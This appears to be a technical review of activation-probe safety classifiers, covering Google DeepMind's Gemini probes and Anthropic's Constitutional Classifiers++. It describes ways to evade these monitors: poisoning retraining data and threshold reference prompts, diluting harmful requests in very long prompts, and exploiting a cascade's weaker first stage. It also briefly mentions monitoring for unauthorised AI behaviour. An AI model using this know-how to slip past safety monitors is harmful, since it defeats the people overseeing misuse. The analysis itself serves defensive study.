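Anyone who can send requests can influence a classifier that learns from them. Suppose a group wants requests about a certain chemical to pass. It sends thousands of harmless questions that mention the chemical, reviewers label them benign, and retraining lowers the scores of all requests that resemble them. Correct labels don't prevent this, because the group controls the mix of examples. An operator can limit how many examples come from one account, though a group with many accounts could get around the limit.

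Threshold resets are easier to manipulate. Shire and Kim replaced 10 of the 1,000 benign reference prompts with harmful ones that scored very high. Only ten reference prompts can reach a 1% threshold, and all ten were now harmful, so the new threshold was above every benign prompt's score. The probes then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts in each of the nine test cases. Checking the labels of the highest-scoring reference prompts before each reset would reveal this attack.

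An operator can also test each new version on secret, labelled harmful prompts, with separate results for each kind of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls a model update and uses it to hide one kind of harm from the probe. For one of three kinds, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without triggering a check on AUROC or on the estimated false positive rate. A test with 47 to 99 secret harmful prompts per kind of harm detected all three successful attacks. Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attack's results, and it works only for the kinds of harm that the secret prompts cover.

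## What developers report from production systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published accounts of probes they built for their own products. Google DeepMind reports detailed error rates on test prompts but little about the deployment, while Anthropic also reports figures for a month of real traffic.

### Long prompts at Google DeepMind

At Google DeepMind, longer prompts hurt simple probes more than any other change in the data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 3,175 training examples included only 41 multi-turn attacks and no long prompts, but some test prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code.

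The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which was instructed to classify the prompts. The first three rows show the share of benign prompts flagged, and the rest show the share of attacks missed.

| Test prompts | Linear, average over tokens | Linear, highest running average | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short benign, flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
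| Long benign, flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Benign security conversations, flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks, missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
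| Automated red-team prompts, missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The first linear probe averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens, each scoring 10 points higher than the surrounding text. The request raises the average by 1 point in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but by only about 0.001 points in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which is too little for any usable threshold to detect. The attention probe takes a weighted average, and it missed almost as many long attacks.

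The second linear probe computes a running average of token scores that gives recent tokens more weight, and uses the highest value as the prompt's score. A short harmful passage can therefore trigger a flag however much text surrounds it, but a long harmless prompt has more chances to reach the threshold by accident. If token scores were independent and a threshold on the highest score flagged 1% of benign 1,000-token prompts, it would flag nearly all benign 900,000-token prompts. The share of benign prompts flagged actually rose only from 1.0% to 13.6%, probably because scores within a prompt are correlated. One nonlinear probe that also used maximum scores flagged 82% of the long benign prompts.

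Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that takes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single odd token has less influence. Like their attention probe, it first passes each token's vector through a small neural network, so it isn't linear. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, reducing missed long attacks to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. Both probes still missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks.

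The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 231 long attacks and 61 benign security conversations, so small differences in the table mean little. The linear probes may also have performed worse than they could have. On a separate group of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues obtained a median AUROC of 0.814 with their linear probe, while logistic regression in earlier work had reached 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes. Better settings could reduce the misses on short attacks, but averaging over 900,000 tokens would still dilute a short request.

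The paper's ranking of the two linear probes depends on an apparent mistake in calculating overall error, which is a weighted average. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 2 for false alarms on benign security prompts and 5 for missed attacks, but the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With that weight, the first linear probe has a lower error than the second (6.2% against 8.6%), but with the stated weight of 5 its error is higher (12.3% against 8.5%). The selected probe has a lower error than both with either weight.

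Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. They don't disclose which probe Google deployed, how much traffic it flags or what happens after a flag. The false positive rates in the table are based partly on real user prompts with personal information removed. But the samples were fixed, so the table doesn't show how the rates changed after deployment.

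### Anthropic's comparison of cheap monitors

Anthropic had already found in 2025 that averaging over a whole prompt works poorly. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared linear probes with separate classifiers of different sizes, all trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 synthetic ones, some altered in ways absent from the training data, and 2,500 that people had written while attacking an earlier system.

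The developers measured recall at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving low rates more weight than ordinary AUROC does. A linear probe that used the highest running average of its token scores did better than a separate classifier that uses 2% of the guarded model's computation, but worse than one that uses 9%. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6%. Retraining only the last layer of the guarded model worked about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25%.

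This laboratory test used no production traffic. The people who wrote the 2,500 attacks were trying to get past other classifiers on other models. Someone attacking the probe directly could look for its weaknesses, so Cunningham and colleagues call for testing it against direct attacks before any deployment.

### What a cascade asks of its first stage

Both companies combine a probe with a language-model classifier in a cascade, in which the second stage examines only some of the traffic. If *f* is the share of traffic that the probe passes on, then

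cost per request = cost of probe + *f* × cost of second stage

A false alarm at the first stage uses some computation and adds delay, but it doesn't lead to a refusal unless the second stage also flags the request. The operator can therefore set a much lower threshold. In the earlier Gaussian example, where harmful scores average 3 standard deviations above benign ones, a probe used alone catches 39% of harmful requests if it may flag only 0.05% of benign ones. If the same probe is used as a first stage and sends 5.5% of benign requests to the second stage, it also sends 92% of harmful ones.

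The second stage never receives the other 8%, so it cannot correct those errors. If it catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives, the cascade catches 83% overall. Cunningham and colleagues warn in the 2025 comparison that attackers can exploit this, because they only need to get the weaker classifier to label a prompt harmless with high confidence.

A cascade also changes the consequences of drift. If benign scores rise by half a standard deviation, the probe sends 13.6% of benign requests to the second stage instead of 5.5%. The second stage's workload more than doubles, which the operator will notice, but users may see few extra refusals. If harmful scores fall by one standard deviation, the probe sends on only 66% of harmful requests instead of 92%. Because harmful requests are rare, the second stage's workload changes little.

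As a first stage, the linear probe that uses the highest running average looks better than its overall error in Google's test suggests. It missed at most 14% of any type of attack and flagged 1% of short benign prompts, although it would have sent many long prompts and security conversations to the second stage. The selected probe missed 42% of the automated red-team prompts at its published threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them, so the table doesn't show which probe would make the better first stage.

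Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. The best version had a lower error than either classifier alone, but the confidence intervals were wide and mostly overlapped. Flash received 8% of prompts according to the main text, but about 3% according to the appendix. Flash doesn't review prompts with very high scores, so a rise in the scores of benign prompts can still directly increase the number wrongly classified as harmful.

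### A month of production traffic at Anthropic

Anthropic's production system uses a linear probe to monitor each conversation while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. The probe therefore checks responses as well as requests, whereas the Gemini probes check only requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

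Cunningham and colleagues found in development tests that the probe worked best when it read hidden states from all the model's layers. They averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, but used a running average in deployment because it requires less memory. Each training label applies to a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation can begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would raise the scores of those harmless early tokens, so the researchers gave most of the weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful.

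When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe therefore affects both which conversations are escalated and the final decision about them. If a change in traffic raised every probe score by 1, the final score of every escalated conversation would rise by 0.55, even if the second classifier were unaffected.

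From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so it would have refused about 500 queries per million. Since nearly all traffic is presumably benign, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't show how many of the flagged queries were harmful, or how many harmful queries the system missed.

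The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the earlier generation of classifiers on production traffic. They also contrast it with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for a system of that generation, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. The probe's clearer benefit is that it reduces computation. A cascade without a probe had a lower refusal rate, 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computation as the new system.

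### Testing before release

Before the production test, Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 recorded conversations from people trying to get information about these weapons. They excluded anyone whose conversations were in the training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The linear probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, nearly matching the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more benign scientific requests, a difference that an average rate over WildChat would not show.

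The probe's errors were also less similar to the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors were to each other, so combining the probe's and classifier's scores further reduced successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for the two scores using the same conversations they used for the comparison, which makes the gain look somewhat larger. But equal weights did almost as well, so the effect of this choice is probably small.

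The developers then had people attack the complete system for an estimated 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts. The participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. They found one serious weakness, defined as a method that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No method got answers to all eight at that level of detail.

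One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. One event is too few to establish the difference. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Attempts by the same person aren't independent, which adds uncertainty. Participants had also found no method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the earlier cascade, which had no probe, but experts outside the programme later found such methods with substantial effort and automated tools.

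### Missing measurements

Neither company reports how its probe's scores or calibration changed over several months. Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate is an average over one month, and it would be the same whether the rate stayed constant or rose steadily from 0.03% to 0.07%. That month included the winter holidays, so it may not represent the rest of the year.

The companies also don't report how often they retrain their probes or reset the thresholds, which is particularly important when the underlying model is updated. Cunningham and colleagues used hidden states from Claude Sonnet 4 in their development tests and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in production, but they don't report whether the old probe would have worked on the new model. Shire and Kim's experiments suggest that the old probe could have ranked requests about as well as before while its false positive rate changed severalfold.

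Developers also don't report recall on real misuse. Recorded attacks and paid testers show what a system catches when someone is deliberately testing it, and the mix of attacks depends on who takes part. Measuring recall in ordinary use would require randomly auditing the traffic that the probe let through.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose first layer is activation probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes also goes to further review. Each case that the probes miss therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the next layer. But this system looks for unauthorised behaviour by OpenAI's own models, not harmful requests from users, so its results would not show how many harmful requests a probe misses.
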